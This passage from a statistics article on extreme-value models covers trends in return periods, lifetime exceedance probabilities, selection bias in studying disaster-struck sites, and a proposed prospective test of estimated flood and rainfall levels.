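Here R₀ is the squared difference between r in the target year and its average over the record, and R is the sum of these squared differences for all years in the record. If r rose steadily for 50 years and the analyst estimates the level for the final year, R₀/R is 0.058. The variance of the estimated centre is then about four times its value without a trend, but the whole factor rises only from 1.01 to 1.04. If warming continues at the same pace, the factor for the climate 50 years later is 1.25.

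That calculation assumes that the trend stays linear and that it affects only the location. Letting the scale and shape change too removes the second assumption, but it adds parameters that are hard to estimate. In simulations, Jewson and colleagues found that each added trend made the stated probabilities less reliable, but their calibrating prior still performed better than maximum likelihood.

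### What a return period means in a changing climate

When the distribution is changing, a return period describes only the climate of a particular year. In the maximum likelihood fit for De Bilt, a further 0.2 °C of global warming would cut the return period of 29.7 °C from 90 years to about 25. So even if the fit is perfect, the expected wait for such a heatwave is less than 90 years as the climate warms.

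For a structure with a known lifetime, a more useful figure is the chance of at least one exceedance during that lifetime. If p_t is the probability in year t and the years are independent, this is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Suppose the yearly probability of exceeding a level is 1 in 100 today and rises steadily to 1 in 50 over the next 50 years. The chance of at least one exceedance in that period is then 53%, compared with 39% if the climate stayed the same. A builder can choose an acceptable chance and set a height to match, but doing so requires a forecast of the climate as well as a model of the tail.

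### Studying places because disaster struck them

Maiquetía and Kelowna would be poor evidence against extreme-value models if they were the unlucky places among many. Suppose that 1,000 places have independent weather and that the models for all of them are exactly right. Over ten years, there is a 63% chance that at least one place will exceed its 10,000-year level. Any place that does will attract researchers, and its model will look badly wrong.

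The selection also distorts later estimates. If the analyst includes the event that prompted the study, the estimated risk tends to be too high, as Davison warned about Maiquetía. Leaving the event out does not make the comparison fair, because places where a model underestimated the risk are more likely than others to suffer a surprising disaster, and so to be studied. We therefore can't estimate the overall failure rate from a few famous failures.

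### A decisive test

To measure the failure rate, researchers would have to choose the places before knowing what happens there. They could publish each place's exceedance probabilities, leave the methods unchanged for some years and then count the exceedances. If conditions are changing, they could publish a new probability for each year. The expected number of exceedances is the sum of the published probabilities, even if they differ.

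Such a test is feasible for 100-year levels. In 1,000 independent gauge-years, such as 100 gauges over ten years, levels estimated by a reliable method would be exceeded about 10 times, with a standard error of about 3. Levels estimated by maximum likelihood would be exceeded about 17 times if the method performed as it did in the simulations with 50-year records. A few thousand gauge-years would make the difference very clear.

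To expect 10 exceedances of 10,000-year levels, a test would need 100,000 gauge-years of records. Rainfall may have enough stations. If the 15,137 that Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis analysed were all still operating, they should record about 15 such exceedances in a decade. But neighbouring stations share storms, so the count would vary much more than it would for independent stations. Sea levels have far fewer gauges, and the 53 around Britain would take almost 1,900 years to collect enough records.

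Researchers could run a version of this test now by fitting models to the early part of many existing records and checking them against the rest. They would have to select stations without looking at the later years, and set the thresholds and priors in advance. They should report results separately for different climates and types of storm, because overestimates at dry inland stations could otherwise cancel out underestimates on coasts exposed to hurricanes.
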